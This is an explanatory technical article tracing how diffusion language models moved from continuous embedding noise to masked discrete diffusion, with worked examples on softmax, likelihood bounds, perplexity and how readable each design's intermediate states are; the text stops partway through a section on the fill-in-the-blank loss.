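# Why diffusion language modelling moved from continuous embeddings to masked discrete diffusion

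## What is a diffusion language model, and what can an observer read from it?

A diffusion language model writes text by starting with a meaningless sequence and repairing it in repeated steps, changing many positions at each step, until the passage is finished. Most language models in use today are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, conditioning each on the tokens before it, and never change a token they have already written.

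Diffusion came to text from image generation, where a little noise makes a pixel slightly lighter or darker. A word such as "fish" has no slightly different version, so the leading designs of 2022 and 2023 added noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network. From 2024 nearly all new designs corrupted the words themselves, mostly by blanking them out, and in 2026 the older approach came back. The choice affects speed, quality and how much of the text an observer can see as the model produces it.

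### One token at a time

The autoregressive case is small enough to work through by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the opening "So long and thanks for" and ask for the next token. The network swaps each token for its embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and after many layers of arithmetic it ends with one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Real vocabularies are far larger, but the textbook's toy version has four tokens:

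| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. For "all", that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. Temperature is a number by which the program divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely candidate, and a high temperature brings the four probabilities closer to equal.

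The program then either picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities or takes the most likely one. Taking the most likely token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. If the program picks "all", it adds that token to the context and runs the network again. In the second step of Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

Multiplying the two gives the probability that the model continues with "all the", which is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is the chain rule, and it works for a text of any length. The product of thousands of such numbers is extremely small, so people add their logarithms instead. Here, −0.82 and −0.26 add up to a log-probability of −1.08. This figure is exact and takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute every term anyway.

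### Corruption and repair

Diffusion begins with a fixed procedure that gradually damages a clean text until none of it is left. Engineers train a network, the denoiser, to predict the clean text from the damaged versions. To generate text, a program starts with a fully damaged sequence, then repeatedly calls the denoiser and uses each prediction to update the sequence slightly. Each call and update together make one denoising step.

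An autoregressive model needs a thousand calls to write a thousand tokens. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) stress in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the number of steps in a diffusion model is a setting, which anyone can lower to trade quality for speed. But fewer calls may not mean less computation. Dieleman (2023) pointed out in *Diffusion language models* that an autoregressive model can reuse most of its earlier computation at each step, while a plain diffusion model has to process the whole sequence again. Newer designs recover some of that reuse by generating text in blocks.

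The table shows three ways to damage the sentence "thanks for all the fish", treating each word as one token. The numbers and replacement words are invented, and an empty box stands for a special mask symbol.

| Kind of corruption | Partly corrupted | Fully corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on embeddings | (0.31, 0.72) (−0.58, 0.10) (0.12, −0.95) (−0.20, 0.44) (0.50, 0.34) | five vectors of pure noise |
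| Masks | thanks ▢ all the ▢ | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| Random tokens | thanks river all the seven | copper the under seven blue |

The top row is continuous diffusion, which adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to embeddings. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual recipe as xₜ = αₜx₀ + bₜε, where αₜ shrinks the clean embedding x₀ and bₜ scales the noise ε. Suppose "fish" has the embedding (1.0, −0.4). With αₜ at 0.8, bₜ at 0.6 and a noise draw of (−0.5, 1.1), it becomes (0.50, 0.34). If the embedding of "thanks" is (0.4, 0.6), the noisy "fish" is now closer to "thanks" than to its original embedding. At the end of generation, the program has to turn vectors back into words, for example by taking the nearest token for each. This step is called rounding.

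The other two rows are discrete diffusion, where the tokens themselves change. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) describes both rules. Each token stays unchanged with probability α, which falls as the corruption proceeds. Otherwise, masked diffusion replaces the token with the mask symbol, while uniform-state diffusion replaces it with a token drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, which may be the original token. With α at 0.6 and the four-token vocabulary above, masked diffusion keeps "all" 60% of the time and masks it 40% of the time. Uniform-state diffusion leaves "all" in place 70% of the time and turns it into each of the other three tokens 10% of the time.

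All three kinds of model compute with embeddings internally. Dieleman (2026) explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that a discrete model corrupts the tokens before embedding them, whereas a continuous model embeds the tokens first and then corrupts the embeddings.

An observer can see which words in the half-masked sentence are settled and which are missing. In the random-token version, "river" looks odd, but nothing marks it as corrupted, so the denoiser has to infer from context which words are likely to be wrong. The row of vectors is unreadable to a human until someone rounds it to words. Random replacement does keep every position open to revision, whereas plain masked diffusion never changes a token after filling it in. Masking has still been more popular for language, which *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) attributes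 partly to its simple training objective and partly to its results.

### Scoring a text

Researchers compare language models by how well they predict text that was not in their training data. The standard score is perplexity, which is the nth root of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the text and n is the number of tokens. For "all the", p is 0.34 and n is 2, so the perplexity is about 1.7. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at every step would score exactly 4, so perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token, and lower is better. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

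The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text is hard to compute. A masked model could fill the five blanks of "thanks for all the fish" in 120 different orders if it fills one per step, or in 541 ways if it can fill several at once. The sentence's true probability sums over all of these. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) note in *DUEL* that the number of terms exceeds the factorial of the text's length, which is already above two quintillion for twenty tokens.

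So people compute a lower bound on the likelihood instead, usually called the ELBO (evidence lower bound). In the "all the" example, suppose a masked model fills the two places in either order with equal chance. The probability is 0.34 left to right, and suppose it is only 0.10 right to left. The true probability is the average of the two, 0.22. The bound averages their logarithms instead, which gives an effective probability of 0.18. The perplexity computed from the bound is therefore 2.33, while the true perplexity is 2.13. The bound never exceeds the true likelihood, so the perplexity computed from it is never too low, which is why *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats that perplexity as an upper estimate. If the model's predictions were consistent, both orders would give the same product and the gap would disappear.

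The size of the gap depends on the design, and usually nobody can calculate it. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) concludes that comparing bounds is an unreliable way to choose between models with different structures. This complicates the history that follows, because much of the argument between continuous and discrete diffusion has relied on such comparisons.

Masked models can be scored exactly if they fill blanks by a fixed rule rather than in random order. Most of the large ones do, for example by filling the positions with the most confident predictions first. For any given text, such a rule permits only one order. Turok and colleagues replay that order, reveal the true tokens as they go, and add up the log-probabilities, which gives the text's exact log-likelihood under the model as people run it. For MDLM, a small masked model from 2024, tested on web text, the bound gives a perplexity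 of at most 22.98 and the exact method gives 21.86. A matched autoregressive model scores 17.54, so using the exact method instead of the bound reduces the measured gap between the two models by about a fifth.

Generative perplexity, another common score, has a similar name but measures something different. A second model scores text that the first one generated. *Beyond Masks* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-2 Large as the second model. The result depends on the second model's weaknesses, and Dieleman cites work by Franca and Tong on how easy the score is to game.

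### Four things an observer might read

When someone calls a language model transparent, or says that it shows its work, they may have any of these in mind:

- A readable intermediate state. If one stops the model halfway, what it carries forward is text, perhaps with gaps.
- A per-position distribution: the softmax probabilities over the vocabulary for one place in the text.
- A discrete draw at each step. The program commits to an actual token, if only for the moment, and the next step builds on that choice.
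- A probability for the whole text, exact or bounded.

A diffusion language model can predict token probabilities without having tokens as its intermediate state. CDCD, a continuous model that Dieleman and others built in 2022, computes a softmax over the vocabulary at every position, but it carries vectors from step to step and chooses tokens only at the end.

The per-position distributions also don't give the probability of the whole text. Suppose a model should write "she sells" or "they sell", each with probability one half. Its distributions are correct if they give "she" and "they" equal probability for the first word, and "sells" and "sell" equal probability for the second. But if the model draws the two words independently from these correct distributions, half the time it writes "she sell" or "they sells". Kuleshov and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to explain why masked models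 make mistakes when they fill many blanks at once.

A readable state may also be only part of the state. DiffusionGemma, a model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts from random tokens and passes a full draft from one denoising step to the next, so at first sight an observer can simply read along. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, point out that it also passes along one vector per position, built from its previous predictions, and that these are not legible as they stand. (Feeding earlier predictions back in like this is called self-conditioning.)

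An autoregressive model offers all four. The text so far is readable, and it is all the model needs to compute the next step, since anything else the program keeps in memory could be recomputed from it. Each step produces a distribution over the next token and a token drawn from it, and the chain rule gives the exact probability of the whole text. However, the model gives no distribution for the token ten places ahead until it reaches that position.

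An observer who can read the state may still not know how the model arrived at it. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding snapshots of the computation, from algorithmic transparency, which means using those snapshots to reconstruct the process. Even in an autoregressive model, a reader of the text can't see what happens inside the network between one token and the next. But any long chain of reasoning has to pass through written tokens along the way, and this is a large part of why safety researchers care about the written reasoning of such models.

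### From tokens to vectors and back, twice

The first diffusion models for text, in 2021, were discrete; D3PM is the best known. Continuous diffusion took over in 2022 with Diffusion-LM, and many variants followed in the last months of that year. According to Dieleman, continuous models were attractive because they could use all the techniques that researchers were then developing for images. Plaid, from May 2023, was one of the last of these continuous models.

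After 2023 nearly all new work was discrete. Kuleshov and colleagues place the turning point in 2024, when discrete models "began to match" autoregressive ones at small scale, though MDLM's results on web text suggest that they had not fully caught up. Between MDLM and the new continuous models of 2026, the table compiled by Li and colleagues lists about twenty discrete models, including LLaDA, and only one continuous model, TESS 2.

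Hybrids of continuous and discrete diffusion appeared in the second half of 2025, and purely continuous models returned in large numbers the following spring. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) has its main claim in its title, and *LangFlow* (2026) has a similar claim in its subtitle, that continuous diffusion "rivals discrete". The big releases of 2026, DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, are still discrete.

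## How did continuous models turn noise into words?

Four models cover the main variations among the continuous diffusion language models of 2022 and 2023: Diffusion-LM and Plaid, from Stanford, and SED and CDCD, from DeepMind. In Diffusion-LM and SED, the denoiser predicts a clean vector directly. In CDCD and Plaid, it predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model computes the clean vector from those probabilities.

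### Diffusion-LM, step by step

In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) trained an 80-million-parameter network on two small datasets, one of 50,000 restaurant reviews and one of 98,000 five-sentence stories. Each text has 64 positions, and each position gets an embedding of 16 numbers for the reviews or 128 for the stories.

In training, a program looks up the embeddings of a text, picks one of 2,000 noise levels and adds that much Gaussian noise. The denoiser receives the noisy vectors and the noise level, and predicts the clean embeddings. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the squared distance between the prediction and the clean embeddings. It also adjusts the embeddings. Li and colleagues tried fixed embeddings, some random and some from earlier language models, and both kinds did worse. In the learned embeddings, words with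 the same part of speech tend to be close together.

To generate text, the program starts with pure noise at all 64 positions. At each step, the denoiser predicts the clean embeddings, and the program mixes that prediction with slightly less noise than before. After the last step, the program rounds each finished vector to a word. A softmax layer gives every word a probability based on the vector, and the program takes the most probable one.

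Ideally the finished vector would lie exactly on some word's embedding, but in early versions it often didn't. Li and colleagues attributed this to the training target, which was the average of the next, slightly cleaner vector and was close to a real word only in the last few steps. When they trained the denoiser to predict the clean embedding at every noise level instead, it quickly learned to make predictions close to word embeddings.

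They also added a trick called clamping, which replaces each prediction with the nearest real word before the noise goes back on:

xₜ₋₁ = α · Clamp(prediction) + b · ε

In the earlier example, the embedding for "fish" was (1.0, −0.4) and the embedding for "thanks" was (0.4, 0.6). If the denoiser predicts (0.85, −0.20), the nearest word is "fish", so the program moves the prediction to (1.0, −0.4). With α at 0.9, b at 0.44 and noise of (0.5, −1.0), the next vector is (1.12, −0.80).

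In this formula the next vector depends only on the chosen words and fresh noise, though an appendix gives a different update that also uses the previous noisy vector. With the first formula, a log of the clamped words would be a complete plain-text record of what one step passed to the next. Later models did not build on this. CDCD tested clamping but left it out of its main model. Clamping made the output more predictable to a second language model, but also less varied than real text.

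### Steering with gradients

Diffusion-LM's main attraction was control. Suppose someone wants a sentence with a particular grammatical structure. A classifier can estimate how well a draft fits that structure. Diffusion-LM represents each word in the draft as a vector, which can be changed slightly in any direction, whereas a word such as "pub" can only be replaced with another word. The gradient then shows how much the classifier's score would change with a small increase in any one of the 1,024 numbers that represent a review (64 positions with 16 numbers each).

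Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the noisy vectors themselves. After each denoising step, their program takes three small moves that increase

λ · log p(vectors | previous vectors) + log p(requirement | vectors)

The first term is Diffusion-LM's own estimate of how plausible the vectors are, weighted by λ, and the second is the classifier's score. Without the first term, the text became much less fluent. This is a "plug-and-play" method because the language model never needs retraining for a new requirement.

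They compared it with two other plug-and-play methods, both built on autoregressive models. FUDGE reweights each next-token probability by a classifier's estimate of whether the finished text will meet the requirement. PPLM applies gradient updates to the network's internal activations. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each task as a rough upper reference point, though this gives up the plug-and-play advantage. Each task had 200 targets, with 50 samples per target. The figures are success rates in percent, except for the syntax tree task, where the score measures the overlap between the target tree and the generated text's tree.

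| Task | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 (beam search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a given fact, such as "food: Japanese" | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Match a sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Match a whole syntax tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given kind of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Match a length within two words | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

PPLM scored 9.9 on the first task. Li and colleagues did not run it on the other tasks because its classifier has no information about position. Diffusion-LM did not need a classifier to control length.

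The biggest gains are in tasks that constrain the whole sentence. FUDGE writes from left to right, so after an early wrong word, its classifier gives every continuation a low score. Diffusion-LM can still adjust both ends of the sentence. In one sample, it produced a phrase one word too long, then dropped a conjunction so that the rest of the sentence fitted the target tree again.

Diffusion-LM can also add up the scores of two classifiers. When it had to state a fact and match a syntax tree at once, it scored 69.8 for the fact and 74.8 for the tree, against 61.7 and 15.4 for FUDGE. But its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 5.92 under a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with 3.52 for FUDGE. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence between two given ones, human raters found no significant difference between Diffusion-LM and an autoregressive model trained for that task.

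These results are strong, but the setting is very narrow. The classifier-based tasks used short restaurant reviews with a small vocabulary of names, foods and prices, and the parser that scored the syntax tasks had the same design as the classifier that steered them. The model was also slow, taking seven times as long as an autoregressive model for ordinary generation, even with 200 steps instead of 2,000. Controlled generation was about 1.5 times slower than FUDGE, though 60 times faster than PPLM.

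*Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (Strudel, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) introduced SED, which used a simpler kind of steering that had already worked well for images. At each step, the denoiser made two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. SED multiplied the difference between them by a guidance scale and added the result to the prediction without the prompt. If a number is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.4 with it, a guidance scale of 2.5 gives 0.2 + 2.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.7. This makes the text follow the prompt more closely, although scales above 4 led to a lot of repetition.

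### A softmax inside a continuous model

A denoiser that predicts a vector gives no probabilities for individual words as it denoises. In *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (CDCD), Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) noticed that it could easily do so, because the clean vector at each position must be one of the vocabulary's embeddings, of which they had 32,000. CDCD's denoiser is therefore a classifier that outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. Training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for autoregressive models, which penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

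The diffusion process still needs a vector, and the program gets one by averaging the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

e = Σ p(token) × embedding(token)

Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), and the denoiser gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The expected embedding is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4), which is neither word's embedding.

A vector between two words is the best guess if error is measured by squared distance. Its average squared distance from the truth is 0.48, compared with 0.80 for guessing "cat". Training pushes Diffusion-LM's denoiser toward the same kind of average when it is uncertain, while CDCD computes this kind of average from explicit probabilities.

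To update the noisy vector x, the program needs the score, which is the direction in which x becomes more probable. If the clean embedding were known to be e, the score would be (e − x)/t², where t is the noise level. CDCD uses the expected embedding in place of e. This is equivalent to averaging the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so Dieleman and colleagues call it score interpolation. In the simplest update, lowering the noise from 10 to 8 moves x one fifth of the way to the expected embedding. A vector at (2.6, −1.6) with an expected embedding of (0.6, 0.4) moves to (2.2, −1.2). The denoiser then runs again on the new vectors and produces new probabilities.

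The program never draws a token from these distributions. After 200 steps it runs the denoiser once more and takes the most probable token at each position. Choosing the token with the nearest embedding works equally well.

*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) used the same weighted average in its Plaid model, for a slightly different reason. When little noise is left, a good denoiser has to output a word's embedding almost exactly. A network that predicts vectors directly has to memorise all the embeddings to high precision to do this, whereas one with a softmax only has to identify the word.

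They also split each token's logit into two parts. One part measures how close the noisy vector is to the token's embedding, which the program can calculate exactly. The network only has to estimate the other part, which measures how well the token fits the surrounding text. Suppose the noisy vector is (0.9, 0.3) and the noise level is 1. The vector's position alone makes "cat" 1.8 times as likely as "dog". If the context makes "dog" 4 times as likely as "cat", the combined probability of "dog" is 0.69.

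These probabilities allowed a new kind of control, in which their gradient steers Plaid's output without a separate classifier. To include a word somewhere in the text, the program increases the sum of that word's probabilities over all positions. To exclude a word, it increases one minus that sum. Gulrajani and Hashimoto show a sample about a fictional aide called Donald V. Davis, which contains "Donald" but not "Trump". They chose the samples in their main table by hand and did not report success rates, so this is much weaker evidence than the Diffusion-LM experiments.

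Another approach, simplex diffusion, made the noisy vectors themselves probability distributions, but it scaled poorly to large vocabularies.

### Plaid and the likelihood bound

Plaid's main purpose was to make continuous models comparable with autoregressive ones. SED and CDCD were published without likelihood figures, and Diffusion-LM's best figures came from a separate version that replaced the embeddings with one-hot vectors, which have one number per vocabulary word and are zero everywhere except at the right word. This version applied a softmax at every step. On the stories, its likelihood bound corresponds to a perplexity of at most 48, compared with 21 for a similar autoregressive model. The changes that improved the likelihood did not improve the generated text, so the control experiments used the original design.

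Plaid trains directly on a bound, which has three parts:

−log p(text) ≤ prior + decoding + denoising

The prior term measures how far the noisiest vectors still are from pure noise. The decoding term measures the error in identifying the tokens from the almost clean vectors at the end. The denoising term adds up the squared errors of the expected embeddings over all noise levels, with weights derived from the likelihood. Earlier models had mostly used other weights, as image models do. In a small test with children's stories, human raters slightly preferred text produced with the likelihood weights to text produced with two of those alternatives.

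The largest version, Plaid 1B, has 1.3 billion parameters. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity is at most 28.3, compared with 35.9 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a tenth as many parameters, and 26.1 for the next size up, which has 345 million. Plaid needed about 64 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* updated the design in 2026 with a model called RePlaid.

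### Embeddings that collapse or grow

In an autoregressive model, the embeddings are the first layer of the network, and training can adjust them freely. In a continuous diffusion model, they are also the target the denoiser learns to predict. If training can also move them, it can reduce the error to zero through embedding collapse, in which "cat", "dog" and every other word end up at the same point, such as (0, 0), and the denoiser always predicts that point. The model has then learned nothing, and its vectors can't be turned back into words.

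The four models avoid it in different ways. Diffusion-LM adds a penalty for failing to recover the right word at the rounding step, and this penalty is high when all the words are in one place. But Strudel and colleagues found it hard to balance such a penalty against the denoising loss at larger scale. Training was unstable, and the variety of words in the output could drop. So they instead took their embeddings from BERT, an earlier language model, and froze them. This made SED dependent on a second model whose embeddings may not be the best for diffusion.

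CDCD has the opposite problem. Cross-entropy rewards the denoiser for telling words apart, which is easiest when their embeddings are so widely spaced that the noise no longer matters. Without a limit, the embeddings grow indefinitely, so Dieleman and colleagues scaled them all to the same length before use.

Plaid needs no special rule because its bound includes a decoding term, which is high when the model can't identify the text. If all the embeddings were in one place, the denoising term would be zero, but the decoding term would be very high because the model could at best guess words by how common they are. Gulrajani and Hashimoto tested each part of the design by removing it from a small model and retraining with the same compute. Keeping the embeddings fixed rather than learned raised the bound the most, from 3.89 to 4.54 (lower is better), while removing the softmax average raised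 it to 4.25.

A newer variation, in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026), does not use squared error in training. The model learns only to predict token probabilities, and the program calculates the average embedding afterwards, for evaluation.

The layout of the embeddings also affects the order in which a model settles its words. A token whose embedding is far from all the others becomes recognisable while there is still a lot of noise. If "cat" and "dog" are neighbours, the model may not be able to tell them apart until late, long after it has ruled out "umbrella". In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman is unsure how much placing related words near each other matters for performance, though many researchers assume it helps.

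### Choosing the noise levels

If we add noise to "cat" in the earlier example, where "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0, 1), a noise level of 0.2 moves it closer to "dog" about once in 5,000 tries. This happens 8% of the time at a noise level of 0.5, 24% at 1, and 44% at 5. A rate of 50% would mean the vector carried no information about which of the two words it came from. Nearly all the useful noise levels are therefore between 0.2 and 5, because below that range the denoiser's task is trivial and above it the denoiser can do little more than guess from context.

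Real embeddings have many more numbers, and the useful range can be even narrower. Strudel and colleagues tracked which word was nearest to a vector as they added noise. With large embeddings, the nearest word changed suddenly from the original to an unrelated one, while with small embeddings it often passed through related words first. This may be why SED did best with 32 numbers per token and worse with 896.

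A noise schedule determines how much time training and generation spend at each noise level. If it spreads that time evenly, most of it goes to levels where there is nothing to learn. Diffusion-LM used a fixed schedule that raises the noise quickly at the start. Plaid learns the schedule that makes its estimate of the bound vary least. Without the learned schedule, the small model's bound rose from 3.89 to 4.17.

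CDCD's method, time warping, measures the denoiser's uncertainty at each noise level and spaces the levels so that uncertainty rises at a constant rate. Each generation step then adds roughly the same amount of information. Time warping lowered the logarithm of generative perplexity from 5.09 to 4.39. Using the new spacing in training but not in generation gave no improvement.

### Reusing the previous prediction

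A plain diffusion model uses the denoiser's prediction only to update the noisy vectors, then discards it. At the next step, the denoiser makes a new prediction without seeing the previous one, although the best prediction has probably changed very little. *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022) introduced self-conditioning, which gives the denoiser its previous prediction as an extra input. The paper's model represents each token as a string of bits and adds noise to those bits, but self-conditioning also works for embeddings.

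This adds almost no computation during generation. In training, there is no previous step to supply the extra input, so about half the time the program leaves it blank. Otherwise, the program runs the denoiser once with the extra input blank, runs it again with the first result as the extra input, and trains it only on the second run. Chen and colleagues put the extra training time at less than 25%, and for CDCD it was 10–15%.

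Self-conditioning produced large gains for text. In SED with BERT embeddings, it lowered the logarithm of generative perplexity from 5.66 to 4.57. SED's samples were mostly word salad with random embeddings and no self-conditioning, but whole paragraphs stayed on topic when it used both self-conditioning and BERT embeddings. Even so, when Strudel and his co-authors asked six colleagues to compare samples, the raters chose SED over an autoregressive model of similar size in 38% of prompted cases and 44% of unprompted ones. CDCD's score improved from 4.78 to 4.39. Plaid gained less by its own measure, improving its likelihood bound by 0.09.

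Nobody is sure why this works so much better for text than for images. It also complicates the theory, because standard diffusion mathematics assumes that the next step depends only on the current noisy vectors. An observer now has two vectors to follow at each position.

### What an observer could have read

Anyone running CDCD or Plaid can stop it halfway, take the most probable token at every position and read a draft. The probabilities also show which words are close alternatives. But the next step doesn't use the draft. The program averages the embeddings and discards the probabilities, which can't be recovered from the average. If a third word had the embedding (0.6, 0.4), the average could be the same whether the denoiser gave that word all the probability or split it between "cat" and "dog".

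Dieleman and colleagues saw an advantage in not choosing tokens early. In the earlier example of "she sells" and "they sell", drawing both words at once can produce "she sell". A continuous model can move the first position toward "she" and then raise the probability of "sells" over the following steps, so the two positions should agree by the end. A model that picks tokens earlier may be unable to change a bad choice.

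So CDCD and Plaid already used a softmax. None of the four models sampled tokens during denoising or kept text as its intermediate state, though Diffusion-LM with clamping came close. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) likewise describes Plaid as decoding all positions once, after the last denoising step.

| Model | Softmax at every step? | Token drawn before the end? | Readable state? | Likelihood bound? |
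|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | Only in the one-hot version; otherwise just for rounding | No, but clamping picks the nearest word at each step and adds noise again | No, though the clamped words are readable | Yes, with the best figures from the one-hot version |
| SED | No, only at the end | No | No | Possible in theory, none reported |
| CDCD | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| Plaid | Yes | No | No | Yes, and training uses it |

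## How does masked diffusion turn generation into filling in blanks?

CDCD and Plaid compute word probabilities at every step and use them to average the word embeddings into a vector. For each blank in the text, a masked model instead either fills it with a word drawn from its probabilities or leaves it blank for a later step. The model learns by guessing words hidden from a text. The mathematics behind this was complicated in 2021 but very simple by 2024.

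### D3PM and its table of replacements

*Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson et al., 2021) introduced D3PM, a general recipe for diffusion on tokens. D3PM corrupts text according to a table called the transition matrix, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each row lists the probabilities that a token stays the same or turns into each of the others in a single step. If the chance of masking is 0.1 per step, the row for "all" has 0.9 under "all", 0.1 under the mask symbol and 0 everywhere else. The mask's row has a 1 under the mask, so a masked token stays masked. Multiplying the tables for several steps gives their combined effect, so "all" survives two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

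D3PM's denoiser takes the corrupted text and predicts probabilities for the clean token at each position. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the table and work out what the text probably looked like one step earlier. Most later discrete models still predict clean tokens, according to *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

Austin and colleagues tried three tables on text. One masked tokens, one replaced them with random tokens, and one replaced them with neighbours in an embedding space, so that "dog" might become "cat". The neighbour table is the closest discrete equivalent of adding Gaussian noise to embeddings, and they were surprised that it performed poorly. On a large collection of English sentences, the perplexity was at most 76.9 with masks, 137.9 with random tokens and 149.5 with neighbours.

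D3PM also showed, in an appendix, that with masks the likelihood bound reduces to a reweighted version of an existing fill-in-the-blank loss. But its training code had to handle any table of transition probabilities, so it computed the bound in its longer, general form. Its best masked models for text also needed a second loss term.

### SEDD and the ratios

*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) introduced a different approach, called SEDD. Reversing the corruption requires the rate at which a mask should turn into, say, "all". That rate depends on the probability of the text with "all" at the current noise level, divided by the probability of the same text with a mask. SEDD's network estimates such a ratio for every possible change of a single token. Lou and colleagues argued that predicting clean tokens was harder to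 learn, and that the loss for it had to be approximated when the steps became infinitely small.

Their own loss is called score entropy. For a true ratio r and an estimate s, the penalty is

s − r log s + r (log r − 1)

If the true ratio is 3, the penalty is 0 for an estimate of 3, 1.30 for an estimate of 1 and 0.92 for an estimate of 6. It grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0. An earlier method used squared error, which did too little to discourage negative estimates, even though a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The true ratios for real text are unknown, so training can use ratios computed from individual clean examples. With the right weights, the sum of the penalties over all noise levels gives a bound on the likelihood.

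SEDD worked with masks and with random tokens. Most other tables were impractical because a full table for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes about 20 gigabytes of memory.

### What the 2024 papers removed

Three groups independently simplified masked diffusion in 2024. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, started from SEDD's ratios. Take the textbook example again, now written as "So long and thanks for ▢", where "all" has a probability of 0.44. Let t be the probability that the corruption has masked any given token. The last position is a mask with probability t, and it is a visible "all" with probability (1 − t) × 0.44. The other positions are the same in both texts, so they cancel, and the ratio is

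(1 − t)/t × 0.44

This comes to 0.11 when t is 0.8, 0.44 when t is 0.5 and 1.76 when t is 0.2. SEDD's network had to output a different number each time, even though the first factor is known in advance and only the probability, 0.44, has to be learned. Lou and colleagues had already found that dividing the output by the first factor helped, without fully knowing why. Because the probability does not depend on the noise level, Ou and colleagues built RADD, a model whose network outputs ordinary softmax probabilities and takes no noise level as input.

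This also saves computation, because if a step reveals no new token, the network's input stays the same and the program can reuse the previous output. A text of 1,024 tokens can change at most 1,024 times. Generating it in 4,096 steps would take about 906 network calls on average, according to Ou and colleagues' formula.

*Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced MD4, a model developed at Google DeepMind that fixed a related problem. The ratios for each masked position must sum to (1 − t)/t over the vocabulary, but SEDD did not enforce this. MD4 uses a softmax, whose outputs always sum to 1, so it meets the condition automatically. Shi and colleagues found that this made training more stable and improved the results.

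*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) simplified D3PM more directly. Its model, MDLM, builds in two rules that D3PM's network had to learn from data. Clean text never contains a mask, so MDLM gives the mask zero probability by setting its logit to minus infinity. A visible token is already correct during training, so MDLM copies it to the output. With both rules, D3PM's long expression for the bound simplifies to a single logarithm per masked token.

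Some of MDLM's improvement came from engineering rather than mathematics. Sahoo and colleagues used a larger vocabulary and a more modern network, and they also improved older methods a lot by reimplementing them with the same care.

When later models returned to predicting clean tokens, they were still learning the same reverse process as SEDD, which had learned ratios. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (Casado Noguerales, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) proved that clean-token probabilities and ratios both describe that process, and gave exact conversions between them. The conversions show why masks are convenient. A mask contains no information about the word underneath, so the model must predict the word from context alone. When words are replaced with random tokens instead, the token at a position may be the original, so it also provides evidence. If the context gives "all"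 a probability of 0.44, then with the 70% and 10% replacement chances from the earlier example, seeing "all" at that position should raise it to 0.85. Some models with random tokens learn the 0.44, and a program that uses it as if it were the 0.85 can produce much worse text.

Casado Noguerales and colleagues also proved that a perfect network would reach the same bound with any kind of corruption. The better bounds of masked models must therefore come from what real networks learn.

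### Why the bound is a fill-in-the-blank loss

The likelihood bound compares two ways of undoing the corruption, one that uses the true text and one that uses the model's predictions. At t = 1 every token is masked, and at t = 0 the text is clean. In the step from t = 0.5 back to t = 0.4, one fifth of the masked tokens should become visible, since 0.1/0.5 is 0.2.

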